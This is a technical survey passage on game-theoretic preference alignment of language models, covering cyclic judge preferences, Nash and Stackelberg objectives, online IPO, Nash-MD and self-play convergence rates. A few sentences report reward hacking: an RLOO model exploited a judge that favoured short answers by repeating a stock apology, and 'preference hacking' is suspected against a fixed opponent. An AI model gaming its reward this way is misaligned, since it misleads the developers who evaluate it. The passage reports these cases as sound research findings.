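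Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured AI judges' preferences directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three language models at a time, showing each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Share of cases with inconsistent preferences | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
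| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. In more than 96% of its cases, at least one verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies were most common when the three models were similar in quality. Some occurred on prompts where order made no difference, so order effects do not explain all of them. These judges are all older, and a newer one may well be more consistent.

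Cycles on single prompts mostly cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole test. They found no cycle among 20 language models when each pair was judged in both orders. Yet only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model was the fixed opponent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Like the five-rater example, this shows that the choice of fixed opponent can affect a ranking even when there is no cycle.

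A judge that combines several criteria can be much more cyclic. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained five scoring models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and had them vote on each pair of answers. With 20 answers per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because 20 answers contain 1,140 sets of three. It also describes a constructed judge rather than people, though developers do combine criteria in this way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in a single model's choices may similarly come from mixing several orderings that are each consistent.

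Strong cycles like the one in the first example are therefore probably uncommon among answers of clearly different quality. The choice of opponent is most likely to matter when answers are nearly tied or when criteria conflict.

### How pair sampling affects average satisfaction

Gölz and colleagues ask how much users could lose through a bad choice of μ. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and compares answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably users choose the answer they like more. A method's *distortion* is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy.

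For the Nash policy, the distortion is exactly

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This holds for any μ, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion if each user supplies a single comparison. If users pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34. The Nash policy then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. For RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, the proven upper bound on distortion is the square of the Nash figure, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the best possible average utility.

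Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy makes the worst case for RLHF and DPO much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Most users love c, mildly like a and have no use for b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Nearly all the answers in the data are c, so a and b are rarely compared. Both usually lose to c, but the minority's votes give b slightly more wins than a, so b gets the higher score. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the limit keeps c rare after training. Between a and b, the trained policy produces b because of its higher score, even though almost nobody wants it. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

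In this construction, μ is very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same, as in the original DPO recipe. The guarantees also describe worst cases, so a method with a poor guarantee can still do well on ordinary prompts.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the Nash guarantee for games with a KL penalty, using the best policy no further from the reference as the benchmark. But the guarantee is independent of μ only with unlimited comparisons. With finite data, the error bound of Gölz and colleagues grows quickly if μ rarely produces some answer. A Nash method therefore removes μ's influence on the target but still requires μ to cover the answers.

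### Random answers and the Stackelberg alternative

In the first example, the Nash policy chooses among three rival answers at random, so two users with the same question may get answers that raters would rank very differently. Pásztor and colleagues object to this where consistency and reliability matter. Liu and colleagues favor the randomness because it keeps minority preferences from disappearing. Their argument is stronger than the objection for matters of taste, but weaker for something like medical advice.

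The equilibrium's guarantee also holds only against rivals that choose their answer without seeing the other one. A rival that could see it would reply to A with C, to B with A and to C with B, and would win 83% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues build this advantage into the game by making it a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader gives an answer y, and the Follower sees y and writes an answer y' intended to beat it. Without penalties, the Leader's best choice is the answer with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. In the first example, this rules out A, which C beats 90% of the time, and leaves B and C tied. In the five-rater example, the Leader chooses A, as the Nash policy does.

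This arrangement turns a game with a changing opponent into two ordinary maximisation problems. The Follower faces a fixed opponent, the single answer y. With a KL penalty, its best policy has the same form as the IPO solution, with y in place of μ. This policy does not depend on how often the Leader gives y, so each of the Leader's answers has a constant value, which is its win rate against the Follower's reply. Each player's penalty makes that player's solution unique. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises, although ties may allow others.

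The Follower can also help a user whose tastes differ from the majority's. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and a user from the first group keeps asking until A appears. Independent draws from the Nash policy produce A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the Leader answers first and the Follower replies to each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%, because no answer repeats until all three have appeared.

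Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They used a single network for both roles, adding an instruction to improve the previous answer when it acted as Follower. They compared this approach with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises an average score, and Nash-MD-PG, which approximates the Nash policy. The judge was the five-way vote described above.

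| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73.4% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80.0% | 59.4% |

The Leader's answers were no better than the Nash model's, so changing the game improved only the second attempt. A second attempt was not enough without training for it, since the Nash model's revisions of its own answers beat the originals only 49.3% of the time. The Stackelberg Follower's revisions beat its own Leader's answers 60.6% of the time and the Nash model's answers 60.0% of the time. Training for revision therefore seems to matter, though the judge that scored these comparisons also supplied the training signal.

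RLOO's results are a reason to be careful with that judge, which counted short, simple answers as better. RLOO sometimes gave the same apology for being unable to discuss politics, yet it still beat the starting model on average. When the researchers sampled five answers from each model and scored the best one on each criterion, RLOO's win rate fell to 33.8%. The Nash model's win rate stayed at about 72%, and the Stackelberg model's rose from 73.8% to 76.5%.

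They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using feedback from a separate 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the starting model scored 8.8%, the Leader 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions, DPO scored highest at 75.2%, followed by the Leader at 71.7%, the starting model at 67.5% and the Follower at 61.9%. The DPO model had learned from the answers and judgements of stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the game. The larger test also did not include a Nash model.

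The guarantee for the original Stackelberg algorithm covers only the average iterate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves that a different algorithm, SMIDA, brings the last iterate of both players to the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

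## Online IPO and Nash-MD: the same loss against the model's own answers

A short calculation gives the Nash policy when there are only three answers. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers need a loss that trains the model toward the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues found that the IPO loss, designed for a fixed opponent, has that equilibrium as its target if the model being trained writes both answers in every pair.

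### Replacing μ with the current policy

On stored data, IPO averages (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))² over pairs from μ. Online IPO averages the same expression over pairs sampled from the current policy π and labelled by a preference model. A stop-gradient treats these samples as fixed data, so the gradient includes the probabilities inside h but not the policy's effect on which answers are sampled. Without it, training could also lower the loss by moving the model towards pairs that are easy to fit, whether or not the answers are good.

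A preference model returns a probability, whereas a rater gives a single vote. Calandriello and colleagues use that probability to weight the loss for the two possible orders of each pair. The target for h is then (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ, which is near zero when the model prefers one answer only slightly.

Online training can settle only at a policy that is already the best one for the data it generates. Putting π in place of μ in the IPO solution gives the condition

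π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

This condition makes it easy to check a candidate policy, but it doesn't directly give the policy because π appears on both sides. In the first three-answer example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is about (0.285, 0.385, 0.330). B's win rate against this policy is about three percentage points higher than A's. The condition therefore requires B to be exp(0.03/0.1), or about 1.35, times as likely as A, which matches the ratio of 0.385 to 0.285.

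A policy that meets the condition is the best reply to itself. If both players of the KL-penalised game use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is that game's only Nash equilibrium.

The target no longer depends on the data policy μ, so two developers with different stored answers but the same reference policy and preference model have the same target. This doesn't settle whether training reaches that target when preferences are cyclic.

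### Why each update matches self-play

Calandriello and colleagues also proved that the expected online IPO update always points in the same direction as a self-play update. In the self-play update, the model follows the gradient of p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, π_ref), where π' is a frozen copy of the model.

For one pair of answers, a gradient step on the IPO loss is a positive multiple of

[p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ h(y, y')] × [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')],

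where ∇log π(y) is the change to the network's weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of both brackets and leaves the product unchanged. Since both answers come from the same policy, the two terms in the second bracket contribute equally on average, and it is enough to follow the one for y.

Averaging over y' turns p(y ≻ y') into the win rate p(y ≻ π). It also splits h into the log-ratio of y and a constant. Constants have no effect here, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one and so ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own answers. What remains is

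average over y from π of [p(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] × ∇log π(y),

and this is the self-play gradient. The two updates differ in size by a factor proportional to 1/τ, which the learning rate can absorb.

Individual updates still differ, because online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both answers, while the usual form of self-play adjusts only one. Adjusting both can reduce noise in the updates. Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, but whether it holds depends on the network and the preference model, so the reduction isn't guaranteed.

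### Why online DPO is different

The only change in the same calculation for DPO is that σ(τh) replaces 1/2 + τh, which makes the first bracket p(y ≻ y') − σ(τh). The linear expression 1/2 + τh splits into a term for y and a term for y', and these become the gradient of the KL penalty. Because σ(τh) does not split this way, online DPO generally settles at a different policy from online IPO, one whose implied scores correctly predict each answer's win rate against the current policy.

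In the two-answer example where 90% of raters prefer y₁, the penalised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 has a gap of 4. DPO's predicted preference for y₁ at that gap is σ(0.4), or about 60%. The true figure is 90%, so online DPO keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 22. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two answers, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if raters are evenly split.

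If Bradley-Terry holds, the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO, just as it is of offline DPO. Generating fresh answers then changes what the model can learn from the data but not the target policy. When preferences are nearly even, online DPO behaves like online IPO with a quarter of the penalty, because σ has a slope of 1/4 at its centre.

### Opponents that mix the current and reference policies

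Munos and colleagues had approached the same equilibrium from game theory. The opponent in their Nash-MD algorithm is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

m(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−β) × π_ref(y)^β,

where β is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the β that measured how reliably users choose.) A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities, so the opponent's log-ratio gap is 1−β times the current policy's. At β = 0.25, the opponent has moved three quarters as far from the reference policy as the model has.

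"MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that limit the size of each step with a KL term. With step size η, the next policy is proportional to m(y) exp(η p(y ≻ m)). In the version that Munos and colleagues analyse, β equals ητ, so the opponent approaches the current policy as the steps shrink. The last iterate converges to the equilibrium for the original τ. Their version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, takes an ordinary policy-gradient step and holds β constant, so its target differs slightly from that equilibrium.

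Calandriello and colleagues combined this opponent with the IPO loss to make IPO-MD. IPO-MD samples both answers from the mixture, while Nash-MD-PG samples one from the current policy and one from the mixture. For β above zero, the expected updates differ, but both methods have the same fixed point (a policy that the update leaves unchanged), which is the best reply to the mixture.

At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, and IPO-MD becomes online IPO. At β = 1 the opponent is the fixed reference policy. Mixing with μ instead of π_ref would interpolate exactly between online IPO and the original offline method, but developers rarely have access to μ's probabilities.

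The mixing weight β also changes the effective penalty. At the fixed point, the trained policy has a gap of [p(y ≻ m) − p(y' ≻ m)]/τ, where m is the mixture. The mixture's gap is 1−β times that, which is the gap of a best reply to m under a penalty of τ/(1−β). The mixture is therefore the best reply to itself in a game with this stronger penalty, so it is that game's Nash equilibrium. The penalty is 14% stronger at β = 0.125 and twice as strong at β = 0.5.

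The trained policy itself is not an equilibrium unless β is zero. In the three-answer example, again with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the best unpenalised rival beats it 51.4% of the time at β = 0, 53.2% at β = 0.5 and 56.5% at β = 1. Mixing therefore makes the policy easier to beat when the solutions are exact. The reason to mix is that it can steady the updates during training and keep the compared answers closer to those on which the preference model is reliable.

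Sampling from the mixture exactly would require summing over every possible text to normalise it, so both teams approximate it by mixing the two models one token at a time. They run both models on the text so far, average the scores for the next token with weights 1−β and β, convert the result to probabilities, and sample. This gives a different distribution over complete answers. If the models give a first token the same probability but favour entirely different continuations, the true mixture makes that token less likely, but the token-by-token version doesn't account for the difference in continuations. Munos and colleagues left the size of the error for later study.

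### Changing only the opponent

The first summarisation test of Nash-MD comes close to isolating the opponent's effect, because Munos and colleagues varied only β across a series of models. They trained every model with the same preference model, a τ of 0.008 and 10,000 steps, and used PaLM 2 to judge the summaries.

| β | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RL baseline | Win rate against the β = 1 model |
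|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 83.9% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | – |

The model trained against the fixed opponent did worst, even against that opponent. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the model exploits errors that the preference model makes on comparisons with the starting model's summaries. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training must also have stopped well short of the optimum. Training against the fixed opponent (β = 1) maximises the paper's regularised preference over the starting model, yet the resulting model scored 93.3% on that measure, while the self-play model scored 98.1%.

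The comparisons with the fixed opponent may have become uninformative. Once nearly every answer a model writes beats its opponent's, the labels no longer help much in telling its better answers from its worse ones. Against itself, a model wins half the time however good it becomes. If this explanation is right, the changing opponent helped mainly by keeping the training signal useful, and the test provides little evidence about whether the equilibrium is a better target.

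The small differences between rows are less reliable. The table shows one training run per setting, and as β increases, the result against the RL baseline falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which looks like variation between runs.

### The 2024 comparison of losses

Calandriello and colleagues then compared online IPO and IPO-MD with online versions of other methods. Each policy had 770 million parameters. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the policies on news articles from the XSum data set and used PaLM 2 to judge the policies' summaries of other XSum articles.

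For each method, the researchers picked the settings and stopping point that did best against an RL baseline, then repeated the training with three random seeds. To compare two methods, they tested each of the three models from one against each of the three from the other, on 2,000 articles each time. SLiC, in the table, is similar to DPO, but its loss falls to zero once the gap is large enough.

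| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| RL baseline | 79.1% | 77.8% |

The standard deviation across the nine comparisons for each pair of methods was between 0.4 and 4.1 percentage points, so Online IPO and IPO-MD were tied, and both were clearly ahead of the rest. The tie is unsurprising because IPO-MD worked best with β = 0.125, which makes the opponent nearly identical to the current policy.

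The large margin over the RL baseline is weaker evidence because the researchers selected every other method for its ability to beat that baseline, but chose the baseline's own settings by a different test. Tuning generally made a large difference. Nash-MD-PG at β = 0.125 beat an RL baseline 59.8% of the time in the earlier experiment and 72.9% in this one. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain why the two papers disagree, since they used the same settings for all their game-based methods.

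The best τ was 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO. This ratio is roughly the factor of four that the slope of σ suggests, although the researchers tried only five widely spaced values of τ.

Setting τ = 1 is hard to reconcile with the theory. At that setting, the fixed-point condition means no answer can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The RL baseline in the earlier experiment beat the starting model 99% of the time. If the same held here, a policy exactly at the equilibrium could beat the baseline in at most about 3% of comparisons, yet online IPO did so in 79%. The training or sampling must have departed from the formula. Calandriello and colleagues read their results as a sign that the two IPO methods were closer to a Nash equilibrium than the others, but they did not search for a policy that could beat them. The experiment is better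 evidence of which training method worked than of how close any method came to the equilibrium.

They also ran IPO and DPO offline over a range of τ values, and the online versions did much better. They warn that the setting favours online methods "tremendously". The starting model could already summarise, so its first samples were good enough to learn from. The online models also trained on the kind of news article used in the final test, while the only human comparisons in the set-up were of Reddit summaries. DeepMind researchers later compared online and offline IPO under tighter controls.

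### Separating the opponent from the source of the pairs

In online IPO, the current policy is the opponent and also writes the pairs on which the loss is computed. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, separate these roles. They draw a pair y, y' from one distribution, ρ, and a third answer from the opponent, μ. The loss is

average over y, y' from ρ of (h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ)².

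If ρ gives every answer a nonzero probability, the policy that minimises this loss depends on μ but not on ρ. ρ determines how much each error counts in an update, and so how quickly the model learns about each answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested several combinations on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with prompts about safety. The 2024 form of online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG about 61–62% of the time, close to the original result. It won only 41–42% of comparisons with a version that sampled at a high temperature to draw its pairs from a much wider spread of answers. Both versions used the current policy as the opponent, so the gain came from the choice of pairs.

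When the researchers rewrote Nash-MD in the same form, the earlier ranking reversed, and the 2024 form won only about 39% of the time against it. Nash-MD-PG may therefore have lost more because of its policy-gradient implementation than because of its mixture opponent. The 2024 form did worst against EGPO, the paper's own method, winning about 34% of the time. EGPO computes a trial update before each real one. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each method optimised that model's preferences, not what people would have preferred.

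Later researchers have also used larger models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three training runs per setting and several general benchmarks. The labels came from a Skywork reward model, whose preferences cannot form cycles, so the comparison tests how well the methods train a model but not how they handle cyclic preferences.

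Later papers build on the 2024 methods. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adapts IPO-MD to a safety game between two different models. *RSPO* (2025) shows that Nash-MD is a special case of a broader family of self-play methods, in which developers can add penalties other than KL.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that Nash-MD, IPO-MD and several successors all seek the same kind of equilibrium. They object that these methods all maximise an average win rate. An answer that half of raters love and half hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable, and a model that occasionally writes something terrible can average as well as one that never does. They instead replace the average over the opponent's answers with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and prove that,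 under certain conditions, a single model playing against itself can still find the new equilibrium.

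## Cyclic preferences: when self-play settles and when it circles

Online IPO targets the equilibrium of the penalised game, but training may not reach it. In the three-answer game, the simplest form of self-play moves away from the equilibrium at every step, and several research groups have looked for ways to make it move toward the equilibrium instead.

### The plain update spirals outwards

Plain self-play raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

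π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. Game theorists call this the multiplicative weights update, a form of mirror descent. Iterative IPO, which resets the reference policy to the latest model before each round of training on fresh pairs, is a practical version of it.

Against a fixed opponent μ, the same update changes the log-odds between two answers by the same amount at every step, and probability accumulates on the answer that does best against μ. In self-play, the win rates change with the policy. The table shows how the policy evolves in the three-answer game from a uniform start with η = 5. The game's equilibrium is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

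| Step | A | B | C | KL(π*, π_t) | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.010 | 53% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% | 41% | 0.035 | 56% |
| 4 | 16% | 63% | 21% | 0.113 | 61% |
| 6 | 49% | 45% | 6% | 0.284 | 61% |
| 8 | 74% | 7% | 19% | 0.584 | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 89% | 1.234 | 74% |

C gains first. Once C is common, B gains, then A, then C again, and each swing is wider than the last. Smaller steps slow this outward drift but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium with η = 0.1, a full loop takes about 330 steps and raises the KL by about 13%.

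The proof is short. Let u_t(y) = p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 be an answer's margin over the current policy. Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate makes no difference after normalisation, so π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η u_t(y)) / Z_t. Taking logarithms and averaging over the equilibrium π* gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) − η [p(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2] + log Z_t.

If π* gives every answer positive probability, the bracket is zero. No answer can beat π* more than half the time, and π* ties with itself, so every answer must tie with it. The normaliser Z_t is the average of exp(η u_t(y)) over the current policy's answers. Those answers have an average margin of zero, so by Jensen's inequality Z_t is at least exp(0) = 1. The KL therefore never shrinks, and it stays the same only if the policy is already at an equilibrium.

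The argument fails when the equilibrium gives some answers zero probability, because the bracketed term can then be positive. If one answer beats every other head-to-head, plain self-play converges to it if the steps are small enough. Under Bradley-Terry, any step size works, because the best answer's probability rises relative to every other answer's at each step.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested several published methods on a similar cycle, with preferences of 90%, 90% and 80%. Iterative IPO, iterative DPO and SPPO (a self-play method that fits each answer's log-probability to its estimated win rate) all circled away from the equilibrium.

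### Why the average still converges

A policy that circles the equilibrium can still be close to it on average. Since no probability can exceed 1, an answer cannot keep beating the policies along the way by a wide margin. Rearranging the update over T steps gives

average margin of y ≤ log(1/π_0(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

The left side is also y's margin over the mixture of all T policies, so the right side limits how exploitable the mixture can be. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, both terms on the right shrink at the same rate. In the example above, the mixture of the twelve policies from step 0 to step 11 is about (0.32, 0.30, 0.37). Its best rival beats it 53.8% of the time, compared with 77% against the last of the twelve.

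*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the mixture's duality gap after T steps by 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence any policy can have from the starting policy. With three possible answers and a uniform starting policy, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 after about 44,000 steps, and the mixture would require saving about 44,000 policies.

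For language models, D is far larger. It is at least −log π_0(y) for any answer y, and the preferred answers in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier had an average log-probability of −247 before training, so D was at least 247 there. A long experiment in this field runs for 18 rounds, after which the bound is informative only if D is below about 1.1.

Serving the mixture would also require keeping every saved model available. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) wrote in the first version of *COMAL* that they knew of nobody who had averaged the outputs of several language models in this way. Developers release the last model instead, so researchers have looked for methods whose last iterate converges.

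### Adding a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)).

INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization), an earlier method from Zhang's group, applies this update to language models. It scores answers against the current policy, whereas Nash-MD scores them against a mixture. The exponent 1−ητ shrinks the log-ratios built up so far, which pulls the policy inwards while the changing win rates push it outwards.

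With small enough steps, the inward pull makes the update converge. Liu and colleagues prove that for η up to τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step multiplies the KL to the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. At τ = 0.1, this allows steps of up to about 0.2, and the largest of these guarantees a reduction of about 1% per step. The limit on η is conservative, since in the three-answer game with a uniform reference policy, the penalised update spirals outwards near its equilibrium only when η is above about 4.3.

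Training against a fixed opponent has no such threshold at these settings. With τ = 0.1 and η = 5, each step halves the remaining error in the log-ratios, whereas self-play spirals outwards. But fixed-opponent training settles on a policy that is easier to beat than the penalised equilibrium.

The penalty also changes the equilibrium. There, an answer's remaining margin over the policy is

p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 = τ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π, π_ref)].

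An answer the penalty suppresses can still beat the policy, by at most τ log(1/π_ref(y)). To get a small duality gap δ in the original game, a developer needs τ roughly proportional to δ. The permitted step size η also shrinks with τ, and progress per step depends on ητ, so the number of steps grows as 1/δ².

### Moving the reference policy

Instead of lowering τ, developers can solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference policy a magnet and replaces it after a set number of updates. COMAL does much the same and can use INPO or another method to solve each penalised game. Both are versions of the "conceptual prox-method" that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004.

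The algebra that showed plain self-play moving outwards shows this method moving inwards. If π is the old reference policy and π' is the equilibrium of the game penalised towards it, then π'(y) is proportional to π(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ). Averaging the logarithm over π* as before gives

KL(π*, π') ≤ KL(π*, π) − KL(π', π).

This update scores answers against the next policy, while the plain update scores them against the current one, and this difference reverses the sign of the drift. The inequality holds for any τ, so the penalty doesn't have to weaken over time. In the three-answer game with τ = 0.1, the best rival's win rate falls from 53.3% at the uniform start to 51.4%, 50.6% and 50.4% after the first three rounds.

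The guarantee depends on making enough progress on each penalised game before moving the reference. If the reference moves after every step, as in iterative IPO, the method is plain self-play and spirals outwards. Liu and colleagues prove that an approximate solution to each game is enough, but a developer cannot easily tell when a language model has reached one. Wang and colleagues therefore move the reference on a fixed schedule.

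A moving reference also loses some of the penalty's protection, because nothing keeps the final model near the starting one. Wang and colleagues object that the penalised equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences. This objection is weaker because training uses a preference model instead of those preferences, and the model is least reliable on answers unlike its training data. Removing the penalty brings the policy closer to the preference model's equilibrium, but the people whose preferences the model approximates may not prefer the result.

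### Taking a trial step first

Solving a whole game before each update is slow. The extragradient method is a faster approximation. It takes a trial step, scores answers by how well they do against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those scores to take the real step. Zhou and colleagues combined this method with a KL penalty in EGPO.

In the three-answer game with η = 5 and no penalty, the trial step from the uniform policy gives (0.28, 0.33, 0.39). B is the best answer against that policy, although C was best against the uniform policy. The real step uses the new scores and gives (0.25, 0.39, 0.36). This reduces the KL to the equilibrium from 0.0097 to 0.0092, whereas one plain step nearly doubles it. With η = 3, the real step reduces the KL to 0.0075.

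EGPO needs a fresh set of comparisons for each of its two steps. Optimistic methods need only one set because they reuse the previous round's scores for the trial step, on the assumption that the policy has changed little since. ONPO, from Zhang and colleagues, and OMWU (optimistic multiplicative weights update), which Chen and colleagues analyse for preference games, both work this way and use no KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

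The table shows how the number of steps grows as the required duality gap δ in the original game shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Most of the rates come from the comparison by Chen and colleagues. "Inner optimisation" means that each step requires minimising a separate loss.

| Method | Steps for a duality gap of δ | Does the rate hold for the last iterate? | Inner optimisation? |
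|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1/δ² | No, only the average | No |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | No, only the average | Yes |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Yes | Yes |
| COMAL | Converges, no overall rate given | Yes | Yes |
| ONPO | 1/δ | No, only the average | Yes |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Yes | No |
| OMWU | log(1/δ), after a burn-in period | Yes | No |

The entry for MPO is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the OMWU paper, had earlier credited it only with eventual convergence in the original game. ONPO's theorem covers the average policy, but its algorithm returns the last one.

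Inner optimisation matters because a neural network gets only a limited number of gradient steps on each loss, and the resulting errors carry over to the next round. In simulated games, Chen and colleagues gave SPPO, MPO and ONPO ten inner steps. All three failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings, and took three to ten times as long to run as the single-step methods. The researchers suspect that ten steps were too few.

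### Assumptions behind the rates

OMWU's logarithmic rate requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability, and COMAL's convergence theorem makes the same assumption. This is a strong condition for language models because they can also write nonsense, and if a nonsensical text loses to everything sensible, no equilibrium gives it any probability. The condition can also fail when all the answers are reasonable. With an even number of answers, it holds only if the preference probabilities satisfy an exact equation, which small changes would break.

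The fast rate also begins only after a burn-in period. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the length of this period that grows with the square of the number of answers and, for typical step sizes, with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Since ε is at most one divided by the number of answers, the bound grows at least as fast as the eighth power of that number. They say the bound is loose, and OMWU converged at a linear rate in their simulations with ten answers. A 2020 analysis by Wei and others had given a bound that grew exponentially in 1/ε.

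The delay occurs because a multiplicative update changes a small probability by only a small absolute amount, so an answer that has become very rare takes a long time to return. If its log-probability is −20 and it beats the current policy by one percentage point, it needs about 2,000 steps at η = 1 to become common again. While it is rare, the other answers can seem to have reached an equilibrium among themselves.

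Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Cai and others that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods including OMWU, even when each player has only two choices. This is compatible with a linear rate, because the constants in that rate depend on the game. In any one suitable game, the error eventually shrinks by a steady factor, but no single number of steps is enough for every game. Cai and others state in their title that fast convergence "requires forgetful algorithms". A KL penalty provides some forgetting, since each update shrinks the accumulated log-ratios.

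EGPO's theorem doesn't require an equilibrium that uses every answer, but it limits the step size η to about 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible answers. That limit is 0.0005 for a thousand answers and effectively zero if N counts every possible text. Experiments use much larger steps, so the theorem cannot directly explain their results.

All these rates assume exact win rates, but training relies on a sample of comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* argues that treating alignment as pure optimisation ignores the cost of each comparison. Zhou and colleagues prove that noise doesn't change EGPO's convergence speed but adds a constant error, which they bound by a term proportional to the noise variance divided by τ. In the three-answer game at τ = 0.1, reducing that bound to a KL of 0.01 would take about 2,200 yes-or-no labels per answer at every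 update. A weaker penalty moves the target closer to the original equilibrium but makes it harder to reach with noisy labels.

### Experiments on language models

In their main test of MPO, Wang and colleagues used the small Gemma-2B model and prompts about safety. They split the prompts into three rounds and compared self-play with a version trained on the same number of prompts without it. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were (lower is safer), and GPT-4o compared each trained model with the starting model.

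| Model | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Harm score, HH-Harmless prompts | Wins / losses against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 21.7% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% / 10.8% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 9.6% |
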